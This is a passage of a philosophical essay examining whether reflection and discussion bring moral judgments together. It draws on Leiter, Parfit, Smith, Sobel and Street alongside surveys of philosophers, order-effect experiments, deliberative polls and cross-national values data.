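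Smyth's arguments still give us strong reason not to assume that a false belief explains a moral error just because the two occur together. He notes that they are also a problem for some relativists. To avoid saying that slavery was right for the societies that approved of it, a relativist may say that those societies' real standards were the ones they would have held without factual mistakes. That defence fails if factual mistakes didn't cause the approval.

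Smyth's question about deterrence also applies to Colin, who says that a smack will keep his daughter out of the road. Ruth could ask him whether he would give up smacking if he learned that it made no difference. If he would, it is worth reading the research together. But Colin can also ask Ruth whether she would accept smacking if the research showed that it worked and did no lasting harm. If she would still say no, her objection never rested on the articles she has been sending him.

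## Whether reflection and discussion bring judgments together

Even if Ruth and Colin would both keep their views whatever the research on smacking showed, they could still think about the question for longer or discuss it with people who don't already agree with them. Researchers have studied how people's moral judgments change when they do this. The people studied read an article, talked for a weekend or, in the case of philosophers, thought about such questions for a living. None had full information or perfect impartiality, so none of the studies observed ideal reflection.

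Studies like these can show which way judgments move in the short term, but not where they would end up. Suppose a weekend's discussion takes Ruth from 1 to 2 on a ten-point scale of approval for smacking, and takes Colin from 8 to 6. With more weekends of discussion, Ruth and Colin might reach the same number, or they might settle permanently at 3 and 5.

A study that reports only the average judgment can't show whether people came closer together. If an argument moves everyone two points in the same direction, the average shifts but people are as far apart as before.

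### People who reflect for a living

If reflection brings moral judgments together, it should presumably have done so among moral philosophers, who know the main arguments, have years to think about them and are quick to point out one another's mistakes. In the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010), the philosopher Brian Leiter develops an argument he finds in Nietzsche that it hasn't. He argues that after more than two thousand years, moral philosophers have reached no rational consensus on any foundational question, such as whether an act is right because of its consequences or because of the reasons for which someone does it. He adds that longtime Kantians don't become utilitarians, or the reverse.

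Leiter thinks the best explanation for lasting disagreement among moral philosophers is that there are no moral facts. He argues that philosophers can make a seemingly sound case for almost any morality, because people's psychological needs differ and someone will always accept the premises. He grants that better information might settle many disputes about economic and social policy. But he does not find it credible that ignorance, irrationality or partiality explains why people who spent their lives on the foundational questions still disagree, especially since many of them were rich enough not to need to favor an answer for money.

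The convergence claim is in some trouble if Leiter has described philosophers correctly, even if he is wrong about moral facts. The best evidence on what philosophers think comes from Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer a long questionnaire, and 1,785 of them (23 per cent) completed it. Asked about ethical theories, 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, which bases ethics on duties, 31 per cent towards consequentialism and 37 per cent towards virtue ethics, which bases it on good character. Some chose more than one theory. Practical questions, most of which went to about 1,100 of them, often produced a clear majority:

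| Question | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | permissible, 82% | impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | impermissible, 75% | permissible, 18% |
| Human genetic engineering | permissible, 64% | impermissible, 20% |
| Eating meat | permissible, 48% | impermissible, 45% |

The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood made a similar distinction in his reply to Leiter. He argued that moral philosophers agree about nearly all concrete matters, such as that we should normally keep promises and help people in need, and that they disagree almost only about far-fetched cases involving runaway trolleys. He overstates the agreement, since philosophers are almost evenly divided over eating meat, which most people do every week.

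Wedgwood also doubted that philosophers believe their own theories very firmly. Suppose someone gives one theory a 40 per cent chance of being true and each of its two rivals 30 per cent. She may reasonably spend her career defending the first theory, though she thinks it is probably false. If her chief opponent gives one of the rivals 40 per cent and each of the other two theories 30 per cent, they could argue against each other in print for decades even though they hardly disagree. Bourget and Chalmers's main figures don't show how common this is, because they combine philosophers who accept a view with those who only lean towards it.

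Philosophers also disagree about questions unrelated to morals. On the nature of time, 38 per cent favoured one of the two main theories and 27 per cent the other. Leiter expects this objection and replies that Nietzsche would have been just as sceptical about much of metaphysics, since he thought philosophers construct their metaphysics to support their morals. A simpler explanation is that philosophical argument rarely settles foundational questions of any kind. That explanation leaves room for moral facts, but it gives no more reason than Leiter's to expect further argument to produce agreement.

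Individual philosophers seem to change their views little. When Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers the same people gave in 2009 and 2020, support for most positions had shifted by less than 2 percentage points. These are net shifts, so they wouldn't reflect ten Kantians becoming consequentialists if ten consequentialists also became Kantians, but offsetting changes like these wouldn't be convergence either.

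### Parfit's high hopes

Parfit had already given a reason for patience at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage. He said nobody could yet predict whether people would reach agreement in ethics as they do in mathematics, and concluded that "it is not irrational to have high hopes" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*). He thought that a majority had only recently come to disbelieve openly in God, and that belief in God had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with how religious influence hampered empirical research before the scientific revolution.

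Parfit's reply weakens Leiter's argument, because two centuries of debate between Kantians and utilitarians may be a short time for such a difficult subject. But it gives no evidence that agreement will come. If philosophers were slowly approaching agreement, one might expect some early signs. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 67 per cent of philosophers favoured atheism and only 19 per cent theism, so religion can no longer be holding most of them back in the way Parfit described. Yet they were still split fairly evenly between three kinds of ethical theory. Parfit could say that a few decades is not long enough, but he set no date by which his hope of agreement would have failed.

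Parfit counts the decline of belief in God as an improvement in the conditions for moral reasoning. A religious philosopher has another objection here, because she thinks that people who lose this belief lose sight of something important. If secular philosophers eventually agreed with one another, she could say that they were all failing to see the same thing.

### What the majorities show

The majorities on practical questions may be better evidence of convergence. Boespflug (2025) surveyed 364 philosophers with graduate degrees, most of them ethicists, recruited through two philosophy blogs. He then invited 136 ethicists from a random sample of American departments to answer similar questions, and 48 did. Leaving out the undecided, 91 per cent of the larger group thought abortion should be legal in the first trimester, and 98 per cent of the smaller group thought governments were justified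 in allowing same-sex marriage. The ethicists were evenly divided on only a small minority of about a hundred issues, including third-trimester abortion and keeping animals in zoos. The results also appear on the website *Ethics Data*.

Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one in both surveys, so many of these ethicists may have agreed before they studied ethics. Boespflug replies that their politics often did not predict their answers. In the larger survey, 80 per cent of the conservatives wanted background checks on all gun sales. But their politics predicted their views on abortion very well. Only 11 per cent of those conservatives thought abortion should be legal in the first trimester, compared with 91 per cent of the whole group. The figure for conservatives in the smaller survey was 75 per cent, but the percentages he gives suggest that it included only about four conservatives.

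Boespflug also argues that when ethicists with different theories reach the same verdict, they do so somewhat independently. Their agreement would be strong evidence if their theories produced the verdict, but much weaker evidence if they started from verdicts they already shared and adjusted their theories to fit. Leiter observes that utilitarians have become good at accommodating other people's intuitions about particular cases.

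Ideally, researchers would test whether training changes people's moral judgments by following them from before their training began. Comparing ethicists with other academics is a poor substitute, but it gives some idea of how large the effect could be. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on eight moral issues. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some of them, but people with strict views may be more likely to become ethicists, so the difference may not come from training. In the 2020 survey, specialists in normative ethics were only slightly more likely than respondents overall to think eating meat was wrong (about 49 per cent against 45 per cent).

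### The order of the questions

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which people read moral cases influenced philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, so expertise did not appear to make judgments more stable in this respect. The cases included versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, someone can stop the boxcar only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path.

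Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that philosophers would do better if they knew these cases well or took time to think. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested this with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were urged to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

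Participants rated each act from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. Diverting the boxcar averaged 3.2 among those who read that case first, but 4.2 among those who had just read about pushing the hiker or dropping him through a trapdoor. The effect was moderately large (a standardised difference of 0.62) and no smaller among philosophers. Those who had to wait took about twice as long to answer, but the order influenced them just as much. Among 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent of those who read about the sidetrack first rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about it second.

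Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster expected to kill several hundred people and chose between saving some of them for certain and taking a gamble that might save all or none. When the options described how many people would "be saved", 32 per cent of philosophers took the gamble, but 79 per cent did when the same options described how many would "die". Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* notes that later research has confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

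These experiments support the unexhausted-capacity claim, since most philosophers would presumably be embarrassed to learn that their verdict depended on which case they had read first. They don't show that philosophers would agree without such influences. Anyone who reflects has to consider cases in some order. If one person starts with the sidetrack and another with the hiker, and each then adjusts their other opinions to fit their first verdict, long reflection could deepen their disagreement. The experiments can't settle whether this happens, because even the participants who had to wait spent only a minute or two on each case. In the 2012 experiment, the order also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find this effect when they looked for it again.

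### A lesson about meat

Students are easier to study than professors because researchers can decide what to teach them. In an experiment published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article and took part in a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

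The researchers also collected 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent for the others. In a second experiment with 730 students, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent after the lesson. The share of purchases containing meat, measured the same way, fell from 51 to 42 per cent, though the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students taught.

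The lessons seem to have changed students' opinions and purchases, but they didn't bring the students closer to agreement. If a proportion p of a class agrees with a statement, the chance that two randomly chosen students give different answers is 2p(1 − p). This was 2 × 0.29 × 0.71, or about 41 per cent, among the students who had studied charity, and 2 × 0.43 × 0.57, or about 49 per cent, among those who had studied meat.

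The students might have been on their way to agreement, since a class that moves from near-unanimity on one side to near-unanimity on the other has to pass through an even split. A year of such lessons might have persuaded almost everyone. Or the one lesson might already have persuaded everyone whom this kind of argument could persuade. The rest may have cared less about animals from the start, or have thought of objections that the article didn't answer.

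The results also don't show that the students who changed their minds saw the question more clearly. In the second experiment, everyone read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Some may have given the answer they thought their teachers wanted, though this wouldn't easily explain why they bought less meat. To learn whether balanced teaching would also move students towards vegetarianism, researchers would have to give them an equally good defence of eating meat.

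### Mixed groups and like-minded groups

The political scientist James Fishkin uses deliberative polls to try to give people a balanced introduction to disputed questions. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads briefing materials that advocates on different sides have checked, and discusses the issues in small groups with trained moderators. The groups also question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone fills in the same questionnaire again in private.

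In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for one such poll, called America in One Room. They spent a long weekend discussing five issues, including immigration and health care. A comparison group answered the same questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats also gave up some of their more ambitious proposals, such as a government savings bond for every newborn child.

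Two parties can move closer on average without their members becoming much more alike. In 2022, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and others studied 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue, drawn from 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or regular tendency for a group's opinions to become more uniform or more extreme. This supports Fishkin against critics who suspected that people in such groups simply conform. But it is less encouraging for the convergence claim, since group members usually still held a range of opinions even after well-informed discussion with people on the other side.

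Discussion can also push people further apart. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited 63 people in two Colorado cities, liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs. The participants met in ten small groups, each drawn from a single city, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group tried to reach a joint decision, and participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussion. On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal on average and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Support for an international climate treaty fell from about 5 to about 3 on a ten-point scale in Colorado Springs, and rose slightly in Boulder, where it already averaged above 9.

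Discussion also brought members of the same group closer to agreement, but it drove the two cities apart. Someone who had studied only the Boulder groups might have taken the growing agreement as evidence that discussion brings moral judgments together.

Several differences between the two designs could explain the different results. Fishkin's groups included people from both parties, had balanced materials and a moderator, and did not have to agree on anything. The Colorado groups were like-minded and had to try to reach a common decision, which gives a lone dissenter a reason to give way. Because the designs differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. The mix of people is probably important, though. A group of liberals will mostly think of liberal arguments, so each member hears new reasons for what she already believes and few against it.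 She may also grow more confident, or want to seem as committed as the others.

The like-minded groups could become more extreme without being stupid or dishonest. Someone in Boulder who heard three good new arguments for a climate treaty could reasonably become more confident if she had no idea what opposing arguments she was missing. Giving people more reasons can therefore push them apart if each side hears only its own. This may have happened to Ruth and Colin, since for years she has discussed smacking with her friends and he has discussed it with his family.

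Philosophers may have a similar problem. Leiter remarks that those in each tradition increasingly talk only to one another, without trying to convince the others. He takes this as a sign that their disagreement can't be resolved, but it may also be one reason it has lasted. If so, philosophers have not reflected in the conditions most likely to produce agreement, and their failure to agree is weaker evidence against convergence than Leiter thinks. The deliberative polls suggest that better conversation between the traditions would soften some of their disagreements, though it probably wouldn't end them.

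### Values across countries

The World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981, allows a rough test of whether moral views have converged over time. In a 2024 analysis of 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that national values had moved further apart overall. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. However, countries near one another became more alike in their values.

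A widening gap can be temporary if every country is moving in the same direction but the rich ones started earlier, because the others may catch up. This can't explain all the changes, because some countries moved in opposite directions. In the early surveys, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis said it was important to teach children obedience. In the most recent ones, the figure had fallen to 18 per cent in Australia and risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

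Such trends are weak evidence about what insight does to people's judgments. A country's average can change without anybody changing their mind, because older people die and younger ones take their place. People's values may also respond to growing wealth, a religious revival or a new law, and what they tell an interviewer depends partly on what they feel safe saying. The surveys don't record whether those who changed their minds had learned anything relevant or thought about the question.

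For the same reasons, the convergence claim would have gained little support if Jackson and Medvedev had found that values were growing more alike. Neighbouring countries may have come to resemble each other because they share broadcasters, preachers or trading partners. An Australian who thinks his country has learned something about children since 1981 may be right, but he needs a reason that a Pakistani couldn't give just as easily for the opposite change.

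## The argument that reason would produce agreement

No study can follow people until they have finished reflecting, so some philosophers have looked for an argument that doesn't depend on one. Michael Smith thinks that when people ordinarily talk about reasons, they already assume that ideal judges would agree. Derek Parfit thinks that ideal judges would agree if people can recognise moral truths at all.

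### What Ruth means by a reason

When Ruth tells Colin that there is no good reason to smack their daughter, she isn't reporting what she wants, and she doesn't think the answer depends on what Colin wants either. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to explain what she is claiming. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if and only if she would want herself to do it there if she were fully rational.
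2. When two people disagree about whether there is a reason to do it in those circumstances, they are disagreeing about the same thing.
3. They would be talking about different things if one fully rational person could want one thing for those circumstances and another could want something else.
4. So claims about reasons presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same things for the same circumstances.
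5. Moral claims are claims about reasons that everyone has, so they presuppose this as well.

In *Internal Reasons*, Smith (2009) calls the connection in the first step analytic, meaning that it holds because of what the words mean. The argument concerns what people's claims commit them to, so Smith can accept every step and still concede that fully rational people might not agree. Nineteenth-century astronomers who discussed the orbit of Vulcan, a planet they thought lay closer to the sun than Mercury, presupposed that Vulcan existed. They understood one another, but there was no such planet. If fully rational people would not want the same things, then on Smith's account Ruth and Colin are in a similar position when they argue about reasons.

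*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) lists Smith's conditions for full rationality, most of which come from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. She deliberates correctly, which includes imagining her options properly and making no mistakes about how to get what she wants. Smith adds that she must not be depressed or apathetic, and that she must care whether her desires are coherent and justified.

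These conditions are thin because none requires her to want anything in particular. Lillehammer remarks that Smith's claim is interesting only if we can imagine people's desires failing to converge after deliberation, and we easily can. Everyone goes through the same process with the same facts, so any disagreement left at the end would come from what people wanted at the beginning. Smith has to hold that the process would remove all the initial differences that matter.

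### Beer, spinach and cruelty

Smith thinks rational people can like different drinks. He prefers beer to wine, and counts this preference as one of his circumstances. Someone who prefers wine can agree that anyone who likes beer has a reason to go where the beer is good, and Smith can say the same about wine. So they agree about what to do in each other's circumstances.

Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes, but not with what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants himself not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Ruth's opposition to smacking is an ideal in this sense, because she would want herself to hold back even when she felt like doing it.

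Smith's full convergence would therefore require rational people to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and to share those ideals, which go well beyond morality. Sobel mentions people who want themselves to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look. They need not think that others are immoral or irrational for dressing badly. Smith would have to say that becoming fully rational either rids people of such personal ideals or gives everyone the same ones, and it is hard to see how learning more facts would do either.

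People can also want the same thing and still be in conflict. In *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View* (published alongside Smith 2024 in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*), Nathan Howard imagines two parents whose children are drowning when there is only one life preserver. Each parent wants to save his or her own child. Smith's theory allows that each has a reason to do so, and if both parents are fully rational, they may agree that any parent in this position has such a reason. But only one of them can get what he or she wants. So even if Ruth and Colin agreed about reasons, their wishes would not always be compatible.

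### Whether reasons need agreement

Sobel rejects Smith's third step. He defends a Humean view, on which a person's reasons depend on what she herself would want after deliberating well, even if other people would want something else. Two Humeans can still argue about the same thing. If Ruth and Colin disagree about whether Colin has a reason to leave his job, they disagree about what Colin would want if he were well informed and thought clearly. One of them may be right even if Ruth would want something quite different in his place.

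Smith also argued that if rational people's desires did not converge, a person's reasons would depend on whatever she happened to want to start with, and that something so arbitrary can't justify anything. Sobel finds nothing wrong with such reasons. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, which gives him a reason to choose chocolate, though he could be just as rational without the preference. He also points out that on Smith's theory, if rational people failed to converge, nobody would have any reason even to avoid pain. He suggests that Smith should instead say that a particular reason exists only if all rational people would share the desire behind it. Then disagreement about honour would not remove anyone's reason to avoid toothache.

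Sobel's reply is convincing about ice cream and jobs, but less so about cruelty. Suppose that Colin's uncle had never cared about children and would not have come to care about them by deliberating well. A Humean would have to say that he had no reason to control his temper with them, unless doing so served some other purpose of his, such as keeping on good terms with Colin. Sobel concedes that Humeans probably can't make sense of moral reasons that apply to all agents simply because they are rational. Smith's argument is therefore stronger if it is confined to moral reasons. He now notes that in 1994 he moved from a plausible claim about what is morally desirable to a claim about everything desirable.

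### The evidence from slavery

Even if moral claims presuppose that rational people would agree, Smith needed a further argument that they would. He argued from experience that moral argument tends to bring people to agree, and he thought the best explanation was that they were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. He pointed out that argument had helped to end disagreements as entrenched as the ones that now look deadlocked, such as the disagreement over slavery.

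Sobel replies that much of the argument that produced agreement in the past was factually or logically faulty. Some of it was addressed to people in no position to object, and some succeeded because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument's soundness. The people who came to agree often already shared a moral education and vocabulary. Two people who both use words such as "cruel" and "brave", which describe and evaluate at once, agree about a good deal before they start arguing, and they may only come to notice that agreement through argument.

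The history of abolition partly fits this description. British abolitionists and many of their opponents read the same Bible, and the abolitionists distributed a medallion showing a chained man on his knees, which may have moved more people than any treatise. In the United States, slavery ended after a civil war, and later generations grew up with the new view and never had to be argued out of the old one. Some people did change their minds because they heard good arguments or learned what happened on the slave ships. But to support Smith's conclusion, a historian would have to show that such arguments and information caused most of the change.

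Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, has no doubt that the rejection of slavery was a huge moral improvement, but he finds it hard to believe that people agree more about slavery now than they did in the ancient world, when it was widely considered a justifiable feature of society. If he is right, one consensus replaced another. We can count this as progress towards agreement among rational people only if we already think the later consensus is more rational.

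Smith needs more than agreement among people alive today. Otherwise, as Sobel remarks, Smith could make himself right by killing the people who disagree. Smith accepts this, and says that the agreement must include every possible being whose desires are immune to reasoned criticism. Sobel therefore asks for a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because they had the facts and reasoned well. Smith had not supplied any. Smith also shared Parfit's hope that ethics would make progress once it was free of religion, but much of the past agreement he relied on was religious.

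Sobel argues that nothing in Smith's account of rationality, or in the history Smith mentions, gives us good reason to expect convergence. None of this rules it out, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### Smith's second thoughts

In 1994 Smith tried to show that rational people would converge, an attempt he now calls a failure. He expected them to come closer to agreement by seeking reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. He thought their desires would change along with their beliefs about what is desirable, because it is incoherent to believe that something is desirable and not want it.

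He illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names he adapted from Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent philosophers. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them, so Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. If rational people would agree, at least one of the two must have started from bad premises. But Smith can't say which without first knowing what is desirable, and he was relying on the agreement of rational people to establish that anything is.

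In 1994 Smith tried to disqualify some reasoners for "group-think" or intellectual arrogance. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had imagined a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm his victims, and Smith called this criminal arrogant. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* finds this reply inadequate and points out that Smith's condition requires unanimity. A single fully rational criminal would then be enough to prevent an act from being objectively wrong. Smith admits that he couldn't say what counts as arrogance without presupposing which desires rational people would share. Westermarck made essentially the same complaint about the "sufficiently developed" conscience.

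Smith still argues for convergence, now from the idea that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. A parasite is better as a parasite the better it lives off its host, and an agent is better as an agent the more reliably it finds out how to get what it wants and gets it. An ideal agent, he argues, would do what it has most reason to do in a wide range of circumstances, without depending on luck. But its later self might undo its plans, and so might other agents. Smith concludes that agents count as ideal only if they want everyone to have the capacities to gain knowledge and fulfil desires, and want not to interfere with anyone who is using those capacities. On his view, anyone who lacks these two desires is open to criticism by the standard of agency.

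An agent would clearly do better if everyone else had these desires, but it is much less clear why he needs them himself if he is powerful enough to interfere with others safely. Smith answers that power can fail, so an ideal agent's success is more secure on his theory than on one that lets the agent rely on power. A tyrant could agree that this is the better theory of ideal agents and still ask why he should want to be an ideal agent, much as Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent.

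Even people who accepted both desires could disagree about cases. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two moral principles that people must weigh against each other, one like a principle of duty and the other like a consequentialist principle. Ruth could object that a smack interferes with the child, and Colin could answer that a child who is run over will never grow up to use her capacities. Like Ann and Ben at the care home, they could accept both principles but weigh them differently. Smith would need to show that the nature of agency fixes the weights as well.

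### Parfit's Convergence Claim

Parfit thought reasons don't depend on what anybody would want. He asked us to imagine a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, although he knows he will regret it. Nothing in the man's desires counts against his choice, but Parfit thought it plainly irrational. He concluded that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they care about now.

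According to Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics*, Parfit thought that the basic normative truths are self-evident, like truths of arithmetic, meaning that anyone who fully understands them has enough justification to believe them. On his view, people don't perceive the badness of pain as they perceive a table, because normative truths have no effects on anyone's brain. But people can be wrong about what is self-evident, so Parfit needed some way to tell whether people really can recognize such truths.

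Agreement has this role in *On What Matters*. Parfit's Convergence Claim is that in ideal conditions nearly all of us would have sufficiently similar normative beliefs, which include beliefs about reasons as well as about right and wrong. The conditions are that everyone

- knows all the relevant non-normative facts,
- uses the same normative concepts,
- understands and carefully reflects on the relevant arguments, and
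- is not affected by any distorting influence.

Unlike Smith's claim, Parfit's Convergence Claim is about beliefs, and it allows for a few dissenters and some remaining differences. Parfit did not think that agreement makes normative beliefs true, since on his view agony would be bad even if nobody recognised it. He needed the claim to justify believing that there are normative truths. Suppose that Ruth and Colin met all four conditions and still disagreed deeply. Ruth would have no reason to think that she alone could see the truth. If neither of them could recognise such truths, they would have no good grounds for believing that there were any.

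Parfit applied the same reasoning to his colleagues. He thought that when people who know as much as we do and have been as reliable in other cases disagree with us, we can't rationally keep our belief unless we have sufficient reason to think it is more likely to be true than theirs. He wrote that "it would be a tragedy if there was no single true morality", and that unresolved disagreement would give us reason to doubt that there are any true moral principles.

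Many realists would find this too demanding, and Smith agrees that versions of realism without convergence are possible. Parfit's rule about disagreement is also hard to apply consistently. Equally able philosophers reject it, so the rule itself seems to require him to give it up. But a realist who abandons the rule still has to explain how she knows that she is not the one who is mistaken.

Parfit argued that people disagree now because his conditions are not met. People often have different beliefs about the facts, or use the same moral words for different concepts. Self-interest, religion and other influences may distort their beliefs. He had also allowed in *Reasons and Persons* that some questions may have no true answer, and thought that this need not cast doubt on the rest of morality.

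The fourth condition, that no one is affected by a distorting influence, causes the most difficulty. Most people on either side of the rent control debate would accept that a landlord's income may distort his view of it. Whether religion distorts moral judgment is more disputed. Parfit thought it natural for believers to conclude that they ought to obey God's commands. Rosen objects that in mainstream Western Christianity, God commands what human beings can recognise as good by their own reason, so belief in God need not have held moral reasoning back. He adds that people without religion also disagree about life and death, justice and equality, and asks from what standpoint we could tell whose intuitions are clouded. If we called an influence distorting because it led people to the wrong answer, Parfit's Convergence Claim would be true by definition and could not support his argument.

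### Three theories at one summit

Parfit's Convergence Claim is easily confused with his argument that the best Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist theories coincide. Baumann (2021) sets out the main steps of this argument in *In Search of the Trinity*. Parfit first argued that the only principles everyone could rationally will to be universal laws are those that would make things go best, so Kantians should accept the same principles as consequentialists who judge acts by rules. He then argued that these are very likely also the principles nobody could reasonably reject, which are the ones contractualists accept. He called the combined view the Triple Theory.

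The first step depends on a claim about reasons. Suppose that the best rule for sharing out a scarce drug would save five strangers instead of one woman's son. Parfit held that the woman could still rationally will that rule, because her reasons to care about her son don't decisively outweigh her reasons to want what is best for everyone. A Kantian might well deny this. Mark Schroeder, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that Parfit defends such background claims on grounds that are neither Kantian nor consequentialist. Even if Parfit's argument is sound, Kantians who reject those claims still disagree deeply with consequentialists. Philosophers from all three traditions have complained that Parfit misrepresented their view.

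The theories could also coincide without people agreeing. Many philosophers favour virtue ethics, which is not one of Parfit's three theories. People who reflected in ideal conditions might reject all three. Or they might come to share nearly all their moral beliefs and still have no theory that explained them.

Baumann thinks that even if people agreed about which acts are wrong, they would still disagree about why, and compares this with a problem in the philosophy of science. Two scientific theories might fit every possible observation and still give incompatible explanations, and then no observation could show which is true. Some philosophers conclude that we have no reason to believe either theory's account of the hidden causes of things. Moral philosophers usually test their theories against particular cases. If Parfit is right, that test can't help them choose between his three theories,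 because all three imply the same judgment about every case.

Parfit's example of agony shows how this can happen on a small scale. Sobel thinks the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays may have a reason to avoid the worse operation. On Tuesday he will desperately want the pain to stop, and a reason he will have later can give him a reason now. Sobel and Parfit could give the man the same advice while disagreeing about whether anything matters apart from what people want.

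Some realists could settle for knowing which acts are wrong without knowing why, but Parfit can't easily do so. If able Kantians and consequentialists keep disagreeing about what makes acts wrong, his own rule requires them all to give up their views on that question.

Parfit sometimes described the Triple Theory as a single theory, on which wrong acts share one higher-level property that includes the others. That would remove the need to choose between three explanations of wrongness. Baumann replies that it would also replace the three traditions with a new theory rather than reconcile them. Kantians and consequentialists would each learn that their account of wrongness was only part of the right one. They might accept this, but Parfit would have to persuade them that the new explanation was better than their own.

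### Persuading someone who doubts realism

A person who doubts that there are moral truths can accept the five steps of Smith's argument and use them against him. Richard Joyce argued in 2001 that moral claims do presuppose reasons that apply to everyone, and that there are no such reasons. To change Joyce's mind, Smith would have to describe good reasoning without saying what it should lead to, and then show that it leads people with very different desires to the same conclusions. He could start with the judge who loves order and is indifferent to suffering, or with Sharon Street's perfectly coherent eccentrics. If Smith could find a mistake that such a person would have to admit by his own standards, the doubter would have a reason other than shared upbringing to expect convergence.

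The Triple Theory gives her less reason to change her mind, because Parfit's argument for it starts from claims about what everyone has reason to want. She doubts that such reasons exist independently of people's desires. Parfit would first have to convince her with examples such as the man who ignores Tuesdays, and she may think Sobel has already explained those.

She might accept Parfit's Convergence Claim about agony without changing her view, since natural selection has given nearly all human beings a horror of agony. She would find agreement harder to explain where it went against people's inherited feelings. Suppose that people brought up in very different societies learned the facts, had nothing to gain, and nearly all came to think that they owe as much to a starving stranger abroad as to one in the next street. She could still look for a cause unrelated to moral truth, but she could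 no longer say that they were only following feelings that had helped their ancestors survive.

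## The argument that enlightened judges could still disagree

Sharon Street thinks Smith could never find such a mistake in some of her eccentrics. The best known is the ideally coherent Caligula, a character she borrowed from Allan Gibbard. He values nothing more than torturing people for fun. He knows exactly what torture does to its victims, he never reasons badly, and none of his other values conflicts with this one.

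Street is a constructivist about reasons. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a summary of one of her articles, explains what this means. What makes something a reason for a person to act is that her judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. Her argument that reflection could leave people disagreeing runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can test a judgment about reasons only against other judgments about reasons that she holds.
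2. Logic and factual knowledge can show her that two of these judgments conflict, but they can't tell her which one to give up.
3. So if all her judgments about reasons already fit together, and fit the facts, scrutiny gives her no ground for changing any of them.
4. One person's judgments could fit together around a love of cruelty, and another's around compassion.
5. So these two people could reflect perfectly and still disagree.

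One of Caligula's victims might tell him that she has a small daughter who will miss her. Most people would take this as a reason to stop, but only because they already think that a child's grief matters. Caligula doesn't, and he may even see the grief as another reason to continue.

Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard reject the fourth step. They think that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing other people's humanity as well as his own, so Caligula must be contradicting himself. They would have to show him where, and he could ask, as Enoch did, why he should care about the rules of an activity he can do without.

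Moral realists usually accept the fourth step. They agree with Street that Caligula could keep his values however much he reflected, but they add that he would be wrong. Moving from constructivism to realism therefore gives no reason to expect Caligula to change his values.

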